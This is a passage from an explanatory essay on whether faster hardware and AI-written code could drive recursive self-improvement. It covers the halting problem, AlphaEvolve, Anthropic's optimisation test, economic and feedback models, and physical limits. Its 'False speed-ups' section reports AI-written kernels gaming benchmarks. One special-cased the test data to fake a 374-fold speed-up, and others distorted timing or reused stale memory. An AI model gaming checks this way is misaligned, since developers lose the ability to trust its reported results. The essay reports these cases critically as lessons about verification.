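This history counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. A fourfold increase in hardware was enough once the algorithms had also improved. As Yudkowsky says, this history shows very little about what extra hardware does for an unchanged algorithm. Comparisons among living people don't help much either. Brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition or disease could affect both. Some people's brains are 25% larger than others', and this doesn't make them superintelligent.

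It is also unclear how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual brains. Humans have language and writing, and they far outnumber chimpanzees, so each person starts with the discoveries of millions of others. If that explains most of the difference, a bigger or better brain might add much less ability than the comparison suggests. Yudkowsky grants that language may have been a one-time gain but doubts that humans have already made every gain of this kind. For example, an AI might be able to copy skills between minds or rewrite its own code.

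He takes seriously the possibility that a research group might run a promising AI on a hundred thousand times its usual hardware and start an intelligence explosion. In his scenario, the AI can already improve itself, and the hardware makes each improvement worth more. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

### The halting problem

Some critics argue that mathematics prevents computers from becoming smarter, however fast they run. Eric Holloway makes this case in *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (Mind Matters, 2021), which begins with a good example. A supercomputer tries to solve *x* + 2 = 5 by checking only negative numbers, while a pocket calculator counts up from 0. The supercomputer never finds the answer, 3, which the calculator reaches on its fourth attempt.

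He then turns to the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this in every case. Suppose somebody wrote a checker that could. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way. The proof doesn't depend on the checker's speed, so a faster computer makes no difference.

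Holloway lists tasks whose general solutions, he argues, depend on the halting problem. They include writing programs from a list of requirements, understanding language, driving without human help, and playing any given game better than a human. He concludes that computers can never become as smart as people, because human-level intelligence would need general solutions to many of these tasks.

The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The proof rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible program, and none of these tasks requires one. Chess programs beat every human player without solving the halting problem. A self-driving car has to deal with roads and traffic, and it can drive better than a human while still making mistakes.

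People can't solve every case either, as Holloway acknowledges in Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem* (2021). If a program searches for the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem and stops only when it finds one, nobody may ever be able to say whether it will stop. Holloway still thinks people are better at such questions than any algorithm, because programmers routinely write complex programs that stop when they should. But programmers usually design their programs to make stopping likely, for instance by having them work through a list of fixed length, and this doesn't require the ability to judge arbitrary programs. Holloway suggests that if people are better than every algorithm, the explanation may be that human minds have access to an infinite, non-physical source of information. He has not shown that people have this ability.

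Mind Matters' *Programmer* (2024) reports a related claim by the programmer Winston Ewert that people can only devise halting detectors weaker than the ones in their own minds. Even if that were true of halting detectors, it would not be a general limit on what people can build, since Stockfish plays chess far better than its programmers do.

A practical version of the question is whether a program will stop within a set time. *the halting problem has nothing to do with computers* (2019) points out that this is trivially decidable in theory, although the calculation may take too long to carry out. One way to find out whether a program stops within a billion steps is to run it for that many. A faster machine does help here, since one 200 times as fast could check 200 billion steps in the same time.

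Holloway's other argument is hard to reconcile with the halting problem. In Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (2021), he counts a system as smart only if it can produce output that is unexpected to someone who fully understands its parts and how they interact. He says no computer can pass this test, because anyone can completely understand how it operates. But the halting problem shows that even a complete description of a program isn't always enough to predict whether it will stop.

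Walsh makes the more careful claim that no increase in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. He also expects some problems to be so hard that even a superhuman AI couldn't find good approximate answers. Yampolskiy agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but replies that an AI doesn't need to solve them to be superintelligent. It could surpass people on the many solvable problems, which exist at every level of difficulty.

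## Adapting an AI's software to new hardware

Unlike Minesweeper, an AI that can program might rewrite its own software for a supercomputer, and its developers certainly can. The Minesweeper objection concerns a fixed program, so it doesn't show how much rewriting can achieve or how long it takes.

### The steps involved

Suppose a developer, or the AI itself, has moved a language model to a new machine and wants to make full use of it. The work goes roughly like this:

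1. Measure where the program loses time. A profiler, which records how long each part of a program takes, shows whether the chips are calculating, waiting for memory or waiting for each other.
2. Rewrite the low-level code, mainly the kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication.
3. Change the model's design to suit the chips, for example by altering the number of layers or the type of attention.
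4. Retrain the model, because the old weights fit the old design.
5. Verify that the new version is better than the old one.

The first two steps need only short test runs on the new machine. A new kernel should give the same outputs as the old one in less time, and a programmer can check both within minutes. But the result is the same model running faster, and the speedup is limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if kernels already run at 50% efficiency, better ones can at most double the speed.

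Changing a model's design can make it more capable, but this requires new training experiments, because nobody can calculate in advance how well a new design will learn. The results of small experiments can also be misleading, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers showed. Retraining may then occupy the whole machine for weeks or months. Verifying a new model also takes longer than verifying a kernel, since the model has to do well on many kinds of task, some of which can't be checked automatically.

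### Yampolskiy and Benthall on what matters most

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes a system that performs better from one that gets better at improving itself. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the second kind. A system that buys more memory will probably perform better, but it is no better at improving itself. To improve itself recursively, it would have to invent a faster type of memory. This distinction underlies his view that a system needs new algorithms, not just faster hardware, to get better at improving itself.

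He also gives an example of self-improvement that soon stops. A program that optimises other programs for speed can optimise its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The program would then do its job faster, but it could still apply only the same optimisations.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about where an AI should look for gains. He starts from a formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

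rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the AI does the work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. But the AI may make the easy improvements first, which would raise recalcitrance too. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, their ratio stays constant and intelligence grows only linearly.

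Benthall then considers prediction, which he treats as a critical part of intelligence. In his model, an AI starts with some beliefs and updates them on data using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate the update more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
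- It could start with better beliefs, but it has no basis for choosing them apart from data.
- It could get better data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from the outside world.

He concludes that rewriting algorithms would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, and that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

A limit may be very far away, which weakens this argument. The matrix multiplication program on the MIT server became about 53,000 times as fast before it reached half of the hardware's peak speed. Perfect Bayesian updating is far too slow for most realistic problems, so practical systems use approximations, which better algorithms can improve a great deal.

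Benthall could answer that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require hardware and produce data. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Somebody has to find the new algorithm, as Yampolskiy says, but the search may depend on the resources that Benthall emphasises.

### Gains from AI-written code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs by trial and error. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the next round builds on the best correct programs.

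Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide and sped up a version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%.

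Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so AI sped up the training of its own successors, though only slightly. AlphaEvolve has also adapted hardware to software by removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's own type of AI chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that chip designers now use the system regularly, and that in two days it found better rules for managing a cache, a job that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company outside Google, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Google's. All of these results come from Google, which makes AlphaEvolve.

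Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to cut the code's running time as far as it can. The faster version must still pass the tests for correct results that the original passed. The model can rewrite the code, time it and try again.

| Who did the task | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3 times |
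| Skilled human researcher, 4 to 8 hours | about 4 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 52 times |

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up for real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. A training run that already uses 40% of a chip's peak speed could become at most two and a half times as fast through better use of the chip. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not say how long Mythos Preview worked or how far a person could get in a month.

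### False speed-ups

Independent researchers have tested AI-written kernels on KernelBench, a set of 250 programming problems. In each problem, a model must write a faster version of code that uses PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that much of the apparent speed-up came from two faults in the test.

The first problem was an unfairly slow baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices much faster with negligible loss of accuracy. A programmer can switch it on in PyTorch with one line of code, but the standard test left it off. An AI-written kernel could therefore seem impressive just by using TF32.

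The second fault was that all the test inputs were between 0 and 1. One problem was to implement ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged. Because the data contained no negative numbers, the answers were correct, and the test recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

Zhang and colleagues switched on TF32 and added negative, larger and smaller inputs. GPT-5.5 still did best of the seven models, but the average speed of its kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times.

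That average understates how useful the kernels are, because a developer would keep the old code wherever it was faster. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the short chains of operations and 32% of the complete models. The test gave models five independent attempts at each problem and counted only the fastest correct one. Models also couldn't time their code and revise it, as they can in AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's test.

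Other groups have found different tricks. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a training process that learned to distort the timing by creating extra queues of work on the chip. This gave a reported speed-up of 18 times, although the calculation was no faster. *Kevin* (2025) describes a flaw that let a kernel pass after calculating only part of the result, because it could reuse memory that still held the correct answer. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recounts how Lange and colleagues corrected earlier results from the company Sakana AI. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and excluding the flawed problems reduced the average speed-up from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

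These cases show why verification belongs in the list of steps. If an AI installed the false ReLU kernel in its own software, every later calculation that applied the kernel to negative numbers would go wrong. If the checker is faulty, using faster hardware to try more kernels would probably let more mistakes through.

### Hardware for experiments

Better hardware also helps indirectly. It lets researchers test more ideas, as it did in chess programming, and in AI it also lets them test at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. More computing power also makes it easier to find a workable algorithm, since one too inefficient for the old machine may be good enough for the new one.

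People disagree about what would happen if AI supplied an enormous amount of research labour but the supply of chips stayed the same. Some expect progress to stall while the researchers wait for experiments. Others expect better researchers to choose more informative experiments and learn more from small ones.

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

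R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*R* is research output, *L* is research labour by people or AI, *E* is the compute available for experiments, and *a* is the weight given to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1−a). In this table, *a* is one half and compute is fixed.

| Increase in research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
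|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 2.00 times |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half serial, so output can at most double. When σ is 1 or more, output can keep growing without any extra compute. A fairly small difference in σ therefore determines whether the improvement is brief or very large.

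Nobody has measured σ reliably. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones. They suggest that AI companies could measure σ by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

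An experiment at Anthropic gives each side some support. AI agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, so a lot of automated research apparently doesn't need a huge cluster. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and finding a method that does might take much larger experiments.

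AI researchers run on chips too, so if a company has a fixed number of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started very small, but growth like that could soon make running AI researchers compete with experiments for chips.

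### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in chips, human researchers or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the percentage gain in the efficiency of algorithms from 1% more research effort. They put it at about 1, because both seem to have tripled each year.
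- The effect of AI on research is the gain in research effort when AI models become one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, which means that algorithms three times as efficient raise a model's score by about 7 points.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

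To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives roughly that fourfold increase. Since 9% is below 15%, the feedback does not yet seem strong enough.

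The staff survey probably overstates the gain, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it covers only the part of research that people do. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would multiply total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point, which would make the feedback much too weak.

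Other reasonable assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also list a newer estimate of ten times. That figure would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average, and they believe the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point. Their finding is therefore a reasonable best guess rather than strong evidence that the threshold is far away.

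Even if research did accelerate, the gains might be limited to certain tasks. AI could become very good at optimising code, where results are easy to check, without improving much at work that is harder to check. Progress might also come in spurts, as AI improves one part of the software until another part limits further gains.

Fixed hardware could be a limit in a further way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest improvements in algorithms pay off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

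capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. If both equal 10, capability is 100. Raising only *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because the smaller number limits capability. Raising *T* to 1,000 as well brings capability to a million. Under this formula, an AI could invent better algorithms and have to wait for the hardware to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have them. If chips stopped improving, researchers might look for different kinds of algorithms.

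### Burtsev on feedback and physical limits

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold with a model that also includes delays. He calculates a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists calculate how many people each patient infects:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share that survives development / rate at which progress gets harder

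Suppose a small improvement in AI could make later research 3% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost in testing and integration, and the next improvements are 2% harder to find. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the effect fades over successive rounds. If none of the benefit were lost, the number would be 1.5 and the effect would compound, at least until progress became harder.

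This formula does not include the amount of computing power. In Burtsev's basic model, more compute makes research faster without making it self-amplifying, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving its own improvement. Each new model also takes time to develop. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, an improvement could grow by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year, however powerful the hardware. Burtsev notes that extra compute could also shorten the cycle or let more of each benefit survive. The basic model omits these effects, so its separation of compute from feedback is partly an assumption.

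He treats physical limits separately. Better software may make a more capable AI possible in principle before there are enough chips and electricity to run it. In his example, a superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of a human-level AI, and available compute grows by about 28% a year. In one of his scenarios, the software takes about 12 years to advance from human level to superintelligence.

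If the world has eight times the compute needed for human-level AI when the software for it is ready, hardware does not delay superintelligence. If it has only twice as much as needed, compute must grow another fiftyfold, which takes about 16 years at the assumed growth rate and delays superintelligence by about four years. If it has three-quarters of what is needed, human-level AI itself arrives about a year late. Burtsev chose these numbers to show how the limit works, not as forecasts.

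His growth rate is much lower than the recent one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase would take a little over three years, so hardware would not delay the 12-year scenario. It would still delay Burtsev's fastest scenario, in which the software makes the same progress in less than six months, so hardware limits matter most in the scenarios where AI rewrites its software fastest.

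The recent growth rate may not last either, because data centres need power, money and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
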